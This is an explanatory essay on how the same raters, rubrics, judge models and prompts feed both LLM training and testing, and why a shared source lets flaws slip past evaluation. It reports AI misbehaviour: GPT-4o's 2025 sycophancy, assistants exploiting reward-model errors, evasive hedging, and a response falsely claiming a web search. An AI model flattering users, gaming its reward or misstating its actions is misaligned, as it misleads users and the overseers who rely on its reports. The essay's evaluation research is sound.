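# Shared human judgment and data in AI training and AI evaluation

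## How the same people, rules and prompts enter both training and testing

Developers of large language models use human judgment both during and after training. During training, people's opinions of sample answers steer the model toward some kinds of answer and away from others. After training, people's opinions help to decide whether the model behaves well enough for release. Both sets of opinions often depend on the same people, the same written rules, the same prompts, or the same ideas inside the company about what might go wrong. Anything like this that shapes both the training signal and the test is a shared source. If a shared source contains a mistake, training can put a flaw into the model that the test then misses. The result is a shared error, which some papers call a "common-mode error".

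OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train and to test an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The ratings were a new training signal, and the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, and the new signal probably amplified the shift. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their reaction partly by the same kind of ratings. Those users seemed to like it. The results on in-house question sets also "generally looked good", but none of the sets tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user data and test results, released the update,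 and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete.

OpenAI suspected that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes that had each looked good alone but together caused the sycophancy, by weakening an older reward signal that had kept it in check. The trial also measured usage patterns and side-by-side preferences. Still, users who enjoy agreement will reward it when their clicks train the model, and so will new users with the same taste when their clicks test it.

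### From raters' choices to a trained model

Raters are people who compare or score a model's answers. Developers pay or ask some of them to do this, and others are users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The standard way to train a model on their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and records in detail who supplied which data. InstructGPT has since been replaced, but developers still use the same basic steps.

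The process starts with prompts, the requests that the model has to answer. A developer draws them from a mix of requests and situations called the prompt distribution. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the earliest prompts because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at the time. Most later prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's trial page. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees, which skewed the requests toward people connected to the company.

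About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the hiring site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, wrote good answers for the model to imitate in a first round of training on about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst for some 33,000 prompts, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI's researchers had chosen these contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Their preferences therefore influenced the data indirectly, and Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as to the contractors'.

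The rankings go into a reward model. This is a separate model that learns from raters' choices to predict which answer they would prefer, and then scores new answers during training. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{raters prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

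Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the model, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

This formula does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If raters prefer correct answers and also prefer long ones, $r$ reflects both preferences. Averaging over more raters reduces errors that vary randomly from rater to rater, but it does not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction at once, though it offers no new experiment to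 test this hypothesis.

In the last step the model trains against the reward model. OpenAI gave InstructGPT about 31,000 further customer prompts, this time with no human labels at all. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In place of the bare score, the algorithm maximized

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

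where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the version that had learned by imitation, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. (The main version of InstructGPT also had an extra term that kept up its skill on ordinary text.) The penalty limits how far training can exploit oddities in the reward model. It cannot tell an oddity from a merit, so a preference that most of the raters held will still come through.

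### What goes into a behavioral test

A behavioral test has similar parts: prompts, the trained model's answers, a scorer, and a pass mark or some other rule for interpreting the result. InstructGPT's main test used prompts from the same source as the training prompts, but from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. The same team of contractors scored the answers. The test compared models instead of using a pass mark. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen opening prompt. In a small check, raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

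The overlap was not complete. During training, the instructions told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final test, they told the same raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues explain. OpenAI also used public test sets from outside its own customer base, some of them scored automatically. The gains on these were less consistent. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but not when it didn't, and was no better on two measures of social bias. These tests measure different properties from overall preference, so the results do not contradict the raters' judgments, but those judgments could not have replaced the tests.

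The researchers found two faults in InstructGPT by using it themselves. The first was hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected their own instructions, which had told raters to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting what one does not know). Raters may have rewarded evasive answers as a result, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. If the same raters scored a test, they could easily reward hedging again, although the final instructions did warn against vague replies to at least one kind of misleading question. The second fault was that the model accepted false premises. For example, it discussed why one should eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise. A test set from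 the same source would presumably contain few as well, so a model could get those wrong without lowering its average score much.

The scorer in a test and the reward model in training do much the same job. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that a reward model and an automatic evaluation metric both take in generated text and return a number for how good it is. Metrics tend to be narrower and reward models broader, and researchers in each field rarely cite the other, but one can be used in place of the other. Gehrmann tested a small translation metric from 2022 on a benchmark meant for reward models, in which it had to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the far larger GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

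Reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of instrument, so they can have the same defects, such as a bias toward long answers, confident wording or style over content. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, warns against letting one instrument replace the other. Using the same reward model to train a model and then grade it would be the clearest breach of that advice. Training and evaluation already overlapped slightly in 2022, when OpenAI used its reward model's scores to choose the opening prompt for GPT-3 in the comparison above, though this at least gave GPT-3 its best chance by the raters' own standard.

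### How practice had changed by 2025 and 2026

Much of the judgment now passes through written criteria and other models, so forty contractors ranking answers no longer represent the whole process. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria used to score an answer, and a judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Gehrmann notes that Google, in its account of Gemini 2.5, lists rubric scoring among the important ingredients of the model's later training. Developers also commonly use metrics to generate the data used to train reward models, so an evaluation tool can enter training one step earlier, where it is harder to notice.

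Written rules can be broader than a rubric. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior that the company intends for its Claude models, and says that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, it reported that the model "adheres well to its constitution". The same document thus guided training and served as one of the standards for assessing the result. Measuring adherence is a reasonable way to check whether training worked, but a high score cannot reveal a mistake in the constitution itself.

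OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, to conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The guides describe good and bad responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states that they help to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release. Training and testing also drew on the same network of clinicians. More than 170 of them did one or more jobs, which included writing ideal responses and rating the safety of the model's responses, and the network helped to produce the evaluations. OpenAI does not say how many clinicians both wrote and rated responses.

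On more than 1,000 hard conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 92 percent of the new GPT-5 model's responses were in line with the guide according to automated scoring, against 27 percent for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who graded responses found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. The gap between these results doesn't show that the automated score was flattering, because the two comparisons use different older models. The clinicians' result does show that people reading the responses could see the improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of cases, so they often disagreed about which responses were desirable.

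In agentic tasks, models use tools over many steps, for instance to repair a program. Developers train them for these tasks in simulated settings called reinforcement learning environments. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the leading laboratories train models, and cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. Training in these environments draws on a distribution of whole situations instead of prompts alone. When a program can check the result, raters' tastes matter less, but people still decide which situations to build and what the program checks.

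Specialist vendors supply much of this material, and little information about their work is public. One vendor, Surge AI, says in an undated case study that it provided Anthropic with human feedback for training and attacked Anthropic's safety defenses to find weaknesses. It also publishes its own benchmarks. This doesn't establish that the same raters or data contributed to both training and testing, and a large vendor could keep them separate.

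Five shared sources enter training and testing at different places. The last, people's expectations, is the least visible because it affects which tests exist. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but the update still did not have to pass a test for it before release.

| Shared source | How it enters training | How it enters testing |
|---|---|---|
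| A group of raters | Their choices teach the reward model what to score highly | Their preferences or scores become the test result |
| A rubric | Answers that meet its criteria earn more reward | Answers that meet its criteria earn a better grade |
| A judge model | It supplies the reward, or labels answers for a reward model | It grades the trained model's answers |
| A set of prompts | The model practices on these requests and situations | The test cases come from the same mix |
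| An expectation about what can go wrong | Developers train against the failures they foresee | Developers write tests for the failures they foresee |

### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

Developers usually support a claim that a model is safe or honest with a training-design argument and behavioral evidence. A training-design argument is a case that the model has some property because of how the developer trained it. For the mental health work, the argument would be roughly that clinicians described good responses and training rewarded responses that fit the description, so the model should now respond well to people in distress. Behavioral evidence, such as the 92 percent figure, is what people observe the trained model do in tests or in use.

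Both arguments depend on the same guide, so they are not independent reasons to believe the same thing. If the guide had left out some way of doing harm, training would not have discouraged it, and the first argument would fail on that point. A scorer working from the guide would not have marked it down either, so the test result could still be 92 percent.

The test would still have been worth running, because training often fails to teach what the developer intended. The earlier GPT-5 scored 27 percent, which shows that a test built on the guide can expose a model that falls short of it. A passed test therefore still has some value when it shares a source with training. The useful question is how much behavioral evidence adds to a training-design argument when both rest on the same raters, rules, judge, prompts or expectations.

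## What a passed test shows when it shares a source with training

Passing a test is evidence that a model lacks a flaw if a model with that flaw would probably have failed. This evidence is weaker when the test shares a source with training, such as the same raters or rules. Training removes many of the flaws that the shared source can detect, so the flaws that remain are more often ones it can't detect, and the test will tend to miss them too. How much a pass still adds to the training-design argument depends largely on how likely the shared source is to be wrong.

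### What counts as a shared error

An error is shared only if the training signal rewards or fails to discourage some bad behavior, the test fails to penalize the same behavior, and both failures come from the shared source. Correcting the source would then have made both failures much less likely. Suppose raters never look up the references in an answer. In training they prefer answers with invented references, which look well supported, and in the test they give such answers high marks. If they had looked up the references, they would have judged differently both times.

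Two groups of raters with nothing in common can also overlook the same flaw, by chance or because it is hard for anyone to see. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Because errors can coincide without a shared source, a developer who hires new raters may still get some of the same mistakes.

A larger panel of raters mostly cancels out random noise, such as a misread answer or a wrong click. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each score from a panel of judge models as the answer's true quality plus an error, part of which is specific to that judge and part of which is shared by all the judges. Averaging the scores shrinks only the part specific to each judge.

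They also prove that the common part cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge scores flattering answers one point too high. The scores would be the same if flattery really did make an answer one point better, so telling the two cases apart takes an outside check or a further assumption about the errors.

If test questions and their answers leak into the training data, a model can repeat the answers without having the skill the test is supposed to measure, even if the answer key is entirely correct. New questions fix a leak but not a shared error, because the same raters will apply the same mistaken standard to the new answers. InstructGPT's main test, for instance, used prompts from new customers, which guarded against leaks but not against mistakes that the contractors made in both training and testing.

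Over-optimization happens when a developer pushes an imperfect score so hard that the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Its simplest form is a search. The model writes $K$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The winner tends to be an answer that the scorer has overrated, because overrating helps an answer to win. If the errors do not have unusually long tails, Afrin and Shihab show that

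$$\text{expected overstatement of the winner} \;\le\; \bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the judges' average offset on that prompt and $v$ measures the spread of the error that remains after averaging. With a single answer there is no search, and the second term is zero. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7. This is an upper limit, so the actual overstatement can be smaller.

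Over-optimization can occur without a shared source. If optimization exploits quirks in a reward model that no human tester shares, the testers will notice that the answers have become strange. But if the same reward model also grades the test, it will overrate those answers again, and the flaw will stay hidden.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer is worried about one possible flaw in its model, such as a habit of encouraging reckless plans, and there is a 20 percent chance that its raters cannot recognize it. If they can recognize it, training leaves the flaw in the model 10 percent of the time, and a test that they score misses it 10 percent of the time. If they cannot, both figures are 90 percent. A model without the flaw always passes the test.

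Out of 1,000 such cases, the raters can see the flaw in 800, and training leaves it in 80 of those models. The raters can't see it in the other 200, and training leaves it in 180 of those. So before any test, 260 of the 1,000 models, or 26 percent, have the flaw.

Now suppose that separate raters score the test. They also have a 20 percent chance of being blind to the flaw, independently of whether the training raters are. On average, they miss 26 percent of flaws ($0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9$). About 68 of the 260 flawed models pass, along with all 740 sound ones, so about 8.4 percent of the models that pass (68/808) have the flaw.

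If the same raters score the test, they let through 8 of the 80 flaws they can see and 162 of the 180 they are blind to. That makes 170 flawed models among the 910 that pass, so the probability of the flaw after a pass is 18.7 percent. This is down from 26 percent before the test, but a pass from separate raters would lower it much more.

The gap has a simple formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the raters are blind, $s$ the rate at which training and the test each fail when the raters can see the flaw, and $b$ the rate when they can't. The probability that a flaw survives training and then gets past the same raters is

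$$(1-q)s^2 + qb^2 \;=\; \big[(1-q)s + qb\big]^2 + q(1-q)(b-s)^2$$

The squared bracket is the probability for separate raters, here $0.26^2 = 0.0676$. The last term is the extra risk from sharing, here 0.1024, and the two add up to 0.17. The last term is zero if $q$ is 0 or 1, so sharing matters because the developer is unsure about its raters. If the probability of blindness were 5 percent instead of 20 percent, the probability of the flaw would be 14 percent before the test, 2.2 percent after a pass from separate raters, and 5.5 percent after a pass from the same raters.

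The developer might try to measure how good the shared test is by planting flaws in models at random and counting how many the raters miss. They would miss 26 percent, the same as separate raters would. But the shared test misses 170 of the 260 flaws that survived training, or 65 percent, because the raters are blind in 69 percent of those cases, compared with 20 percent of all cases. Training has not filtered the planted flaws, so a good detection rate on them can make the test look better than it is at finding the flaws that training leaves behind.

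A pass also gives the developer no evidence about whether its raters are blind to the flaw. When they can see it, 728 of 800 models (91 percent) pass, mostly because training has removed the flaw. When they are blind to it, 182 of 200 (also 91 percent) pass, mostly because the test misses it. The probability of blindness after a pass is therefore still 20 percent. The rates match exactly because of the numbers in this example. With other numbers, a pass would be weak evidence for or against blindness. If blind raters always let the flaw through in training and always missed it in the test, a pass would raise the probability of blindness from 20 to 21.6 percent.

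A larger panel of the same kind of raters would not change much. Even if it eliminated chance misses, so that raters who can see the flaw always caught it in the test, the probability of the flaw after a pass would fall only from 18.7 to 18.0 percent.

This is because the model can have the flaw in two ways, and the shared test is good at finding only the second. The first is an error in the standard, where the raters, rubric or rules count something bad as good, or miss it. The second is an error of learning, where the standard was right but the model did not learn it, or learned it only for some situations. In the example, flaws that survive training even though the raters can see them are errors of learning, and flaws that survive because the raters cannot see them come from an error in the standard.

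| Probability that the model has the flaw | Before the test | After a pass, separate raters | After a pass, same raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an error of learning | 8.0% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Through an error in the standard | 18.0% | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| Total | 26.0% | 8.4% | 18.7% |

The raters used in training are better than separate raters at finding where a model failed to learn their standard. If they could see a flaw during training, they can see it in the test, whereas a separate group might miss it. Their test is nearly useless for finding errors in the standard itself. A developer that mainly wants to know whether training worked as intended has good reason to test with the standard it trained on, but needs another way to check whether that standard was right.

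### Whether independent evidence is always better

Philosophers of science have studied a general version of this problem. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examines the thesis that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. On a natural reading, two positive results from separate instruments should count for more than two from the same instrument. The thesis has exceptions, which depend on how an unreliable instrument goes wrong.

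A follow-up by Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, models an instrument that is either fully reliable or fully unreliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one pays no attention to the truth and gives a positive report at random, with probability $a$. If $r$ is the probability that the instrument is reliable, two positive reports from the same instrument are stronger evidence than one each from two instruments whenever

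$$(1-r)(1-a) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable instrument seldom gives a positive report. Two positive reports in a row would then be unlikely if the instrument were reporting at random, so they suggest that it is reliable. With two separate instruments, each report is weaker evidence of the other instrument's reliability.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty scientific instruments rarely give random results. His example is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show particles called neutrinos traveling faster than light. Other physicists suspected a hidden fault in the timing, and repeating the identical experiment would not have reassured them, because the same fault would have produced the same speed. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source has a fixed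 bias, so that it always reports yes or always reports no.

This change reverses the conclusion for a fully shared source. A second report from that source adds nothing because it was bound to agree with the first, while a second report from a separate source always adds something, as long as the sources have some chance of being reliable. Illustrative numbers in Claveau's simplified version of the two models show the difference. Suppose that a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, a source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 20 percent chance of giving a positive report.

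| Evidence | Probability of the hypothesis if unreliable sources answer at random | Probability if unreliable sources have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 69% | 69% |
| Two, from separate sources | 84% | 84% |
| Two, from the same source | 88% | 69% |

Raters who are blind to a flaw are much closer to Claveau's biased sources than to dice, since people who enjoy flattery today will still enjoy it next month. The worked example above is slightly more optimistic, because it assumes blind raters catch the flaw 10 percent of the time. If they had an independent 10 percent chance on every run, repeating the test would help, but slowly. A second pass would lower the probability of the flaw from 18.7 to 16.5 percent. Nine passes in a row would leave it at 8.6 percent, still a little worse than a single pass from separate raters. If blind raters miss the flaw for the same reason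 each time, the developer cannot expect even this slow progress.

Independence also comes in degrees, and Claveau found that moving from partly shared to more independent sources can sometimes weaken the support for a hypothesis. In his model, this happens only if each source is at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Two positive reports from such poor sources may mainly suggest that both are biased toward yes. A developer that thought its raters were this likely to be unreliable would need to address that before worrying about their independence. I would not apply the exact threshold to AI testing, because it depends on how he measures partial independence.

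In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes compare these models with a third, in which a biased source leans toward yes but still responds partly to the truth. Repeating a study with the same source can again be better, because a biased source may still be informative enough for its positive reports to count. The thesis fails for a different reason in each model. A developer therefore needs some idea of how its raters go wrong, not just a count of the tests, to decide how much a repeated or shared test is worth.

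Bovens and Hartmann also found that when a single instrument checks different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen when the checks are weak and the instrument is probably unreliable and tends to give positive results when it is unreliable. Repeated positive reports then suggest that the instrument would give a positive result whether or not the hypothesis was true. A judge model that passes a new system on every property in a long list could deserve the same suspicion.

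The other effect concerns the reasons for trusting an instrument. Scientists often rely on a theory of how the instrument works, and that theory may be closely tied to the hypothesis under test. Bovens and Hartmann show that support from such a theory can leave the hypothesis less confirmed than it would be without the theory. They conclude that independent support for the instrument is better when the hypothesis already looks likely. A developer lacks such independent support if it trusts its raters because of the same ideas about good answers that led it to expect training to work.

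### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers faced the same question before large language models existed. To show that software is safe enough for a nuclear plant, for example, they may combine two lines of argument, or "legs", in case one fails. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of one such case. The claim is that a safety system will fail fewer than one in every 1,000 times it has to act. In the testing leg, engineers run the system many times and look for failures using an "oracle", a means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. In the verification leg, they use logical proof to check that the system meets its written specification.

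The specification and the oracle can both be wrong, and if they rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system should do, they will probably be wrong together. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. The comparison with AI is loose because verification is not training, but a specification is much like a rubric that guides training, and an oracle is much like the scorer in a test.

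In one calculation, the specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the system passes verification, and 4,602 test runs produce no failures. If the oracle is always right in the cases where the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the safety claim is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 0.098, more than 400 times as much. If the oracle instead had an unrelated 20 percent chance of being wrong, the same formula would give a doubt of about 0.024.

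A second leg can still be valuable when it shares some doubts with the first. In another example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give about 0.014 and make the case look three times as strong as it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example of this mistake. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if they are independent, and with probability 0.1 if they always fail in the same conditions. The paper compares techniques for making AI systems safe, not safety evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to a set of tests.

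Littlewood and Wright also found that a second successful leg can lower confidence. In their example, an expert starts 80 percent confident in the safety claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.59 percent, and 10,006 test runs without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96 percent. Both together raise it to only 96.71 percent, so adding successful verification to the tests makes the expert less confident.

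This happens because, with the numbers in this example, a system checked against a correct specification would pass verification less than 1 percent of the time, while any system would pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore a reason to suspect the specification. It raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04 percent after the tests to 3.7 percent after verification, and a system built to a wrong specification is more likely to be unsafe. Littlewood and Wright point out that some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, including the expert's near certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice.

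Adding tests to an argument about how a system was built is closer to an AI developer's situation. When clean tests were added after verification, Littlewood and Wright found no case where they lowered confidence, and they suspect that their model rules it out. In one case, verification alone gave 67.018 percent confidence, and 19,921 clean test runs raised it only to 67.025 percent. The specification in this example had a 43 percent chance of being wrong, and whenever it was wrong, the oracle was almost certain to be wrong too.

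The worked example about raters has a similar limit. In it, a model without the flaw always passes, so a pass can never make that flaw more likely. A pass can still lower confidence in the raters, as it does when blind raters pass every model, and that could slightly weaken claims about other behavior the same raters shaped.

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but they do not yet have an agreed way to account for this kind of dependence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of a safety case. It notes that one defeater can be more likely to hold if another does, but leaves the method for combining defeaters to future work.

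### The argument and its objections

The case for discounting a shared test has four premises:

1. A pass counts against a flaw only to the extent that a model with the flaw would have been likely to fail.
2. Training removes flaws that its source recognizes more reliably than flaws that its source does not recognize.
3. The flaws left after training are therefore more often unrecognized ones than flaws in general are.
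4. A test with the same source tends to miss the flaws that the source did not recognize in training.

A pass on a shared test is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on an equally sensitive test with a separate source. The first premise is a matter of probability, and the third follows from the second. The second and fourth are claims about actual training and testing, and either could be false. For example, if training barely responded to the raters' judgments, the remaining flaws would be close to a random sample, and the shared test in the worked example would miss about 26 percent of them instead of 65 percent.

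A test has to share some standard with training, or it would measure something irrelevant. A developer that trains a model to be honest should test it for honesty, but can change who or what judges whether the model is honest. If training relied on raters' impressions of whether an answer was true, the test can compare answers with known facts. Partial separation also helps. In the worked example, if blindness in the test raters had a correlation of 0.5 with blindness in the training raters, the probability of the flaw after a pass would be 13.8 percent, about halfway between the results for the same raters and for separate ones.

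The objection is harder to answer where no outside check exists. For example, people have to judge how much sympathy to show a grieving person, and those from the same culture or profession may agree for reasons unrelated to what helps. A passed test can then show that the model meets their standard, but not whether that standard is good.

A failure on a shared test is still evidence of a flaw, and if the test gives no false alarms, a single failure proves the flaw is there, whoever scored it. In the worked example, the same raters expose 90 of the 260 flawed models, and separate raters expose about 192. Sharing a source is therefore a reason to discount passes, but not to ignore failures. If a developer responds to a failure by retraining the model until it passes, the test has become part of training, and the eventual pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

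Defenders of shared tests can add that many failures of training are errors of learning. A model may follow a good rule in short conversations but not in long ones, or in one language but not another. The people who wrote the rule are well placed to notice this. In the worked example, testing by the same raters cut the probability of an error of learning from 8 percent to 0.9 percent. How much this supports shared tests depends on whether errors of learning are more common than errors in the standard. The test's results cannot show which is more common, because errors in the standard mostly do not appear in them.

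Finally, testers may have more time and better tools than the people who rated answers during training. A rater who compares hundreds of answers a day might overlook an invented reference that the same person would catch with an hour and a search engine. Suppose the extra time raised otherwise blind raters' chance of catching the flaw in the test from 10 to 50 percent. The probability of the flaw after a pass would fall from 18.7 to 11.7 percent, even with the same raters. New instructions for the test, like those that OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters, might have a similar effect. These measures work when raters miss a flaw through haste, lack of information or misplaced priorities, but they help much less when raters see the behavior clearly and like it, as many users seem to have liked the flattery of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

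## Raters whose preferences train the model and whose verdicts test it

Raters who like something that makes answers worse can pass that taste on to a model in training and then approve of the result in the test. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer, shows how this works. Suppose, to take illustrative numbers, that raters compare answer A from a newly trained model with answer B from an older one. A is worse by 0.5 in quality, but it has a more agreeable tone, and the raters add 1.0 for that. The gap between their scores is $-0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5$, so the chance that a rater prefers A is

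$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

Raters who gave no credit for tone would see a gap of $-0.5$ and prefer A only 38 percent of the time.

A reward model fitted to the biased choices would also score A higher by 0.5, so training would make answers like A more common. The same raters would then prefer the new model in 62 percent of comparisons. The test would make the model appear to have improved, although training had made it worse.

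### Why adding raters does not remove the bias

Collecting more comparisons reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct the raters' bias. With 100 comparisons, the result would usually fall between 53 and 72 percent, and with 10,000, between 61 and 63 percent. Both ranges are well above the 38 percent that unbiased raters would report.

A majority vote on each pair makes the problem worse. If five raters share the taste for an agreeable tone but otherwise make independent mistakes, the majority picks the worse answer 72 percent of the time. With 101 raters, it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

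The bias has to be common among the raters, though. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, if a fraction $f$ of judgments shifts by an amount $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$, however many judgments there are. In the example, $\delta$ is about 24 percentage points. If one rater in five preferred an agreeable tone, the win rate would be 43 percent, and the test would still show that A was worse. If half the raters did, the result would be a tie.

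Training can also turn a mild preference into a firm habit. The formula for the last step of training includes a penalty, with price $\beta$, for moving away from the earlier model. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, it would multiply the odds of the model giving A instead of B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With a gap of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 148. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give A more than 99 percent of the time afterward, although only 62 percent of raters preferred it. With unbiased raters, the same model would give A less than 1 percent of the time. Real training stops short of this limit, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

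### New raters from the same pool

One check is to ask people who did not help train the model to judge it. OpenAI ran a small check of this kind on InstructGPT in 2022, using new raters hired from the same vendors as the original contractors but not given the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that the new raters had similar preferences to the original ones and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent.

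OpenAI also divided its original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. The small difference suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences shared across the team.

These checks are good evidence that InstructGPT did not merely suit the quirks of particular contractors. They provide much less evidence about tastes the groups shared, because all five groups had passed the same screening and worked with the same researchers. The new raters had not gone through the screening, but they came through the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work.

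In the example about tone, new raters who also added 1.0 would report the same 62 percent win rate. New raters who added only 0.5 would report a tie, and the difference would show that at least one group was biased. If the two groups agree, they may both be unbiased or have the same bias.

The larger the win rate, the larger the shared bias needed to account for the whole win. For a win rate $w$, that bias is $\ln\big(w/(1-w)\big)$. InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 gives about 1.7, so a bonus of 1.0 for tone would not have been enough. This is only a rough guide because a win rate averages over many different prompts.

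*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes another kind of separation, which Anthropic tried in the same year. Crowdworkers had compared responses from an early assistant, mostly using their own ideas of what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic split these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained assistants of seven sizes against one reward model and scored them with the other.

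Early in training, the two reward models gave similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training began to give higher scores than the other, apparently because the assistant was exploiting mistakes that the other did not make. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

Both halves of the split data came from the same crowdworkers' comparisons, so a taste that most of them shared would have entered both reward models, and both scores would have risen together. Bai and colleagues note that the experiments "are not conclusive" because the two reward models may fail in correlated ways.

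Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to have crowdworkers compare versions of the assistant from different stages of training, which they say gives a "true" score. These comparisons can reveal when a reward model no longer predicts what crowdworkers prefer, but not whether crowdworkers prefer the wrong thing. For example, crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time. By the formula above, a shared bias of only 0.28 toward the assistant's style could explain this result. Bai and colleagues advise caution because the comparison may not represent real-world tasks.

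Anthropic's researchers found one serious error in their reward models by testing them on a pair of responses the researchers had written. The assistant admitted in the better response that it did not know how US presidential elections work, while in the worse one it claimed to have searched the web and gave subtly inaccurate facts. The reward models strongly favored the worse response. The researchers suspected this was partly because the reward models had learned only from model-written responses. They could recognize the error without relying on another sample of crowdworkers' opinions because they knew which response was accurate.

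Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions lead many raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they do not claim direct evidence that such strain has affected any model's training.

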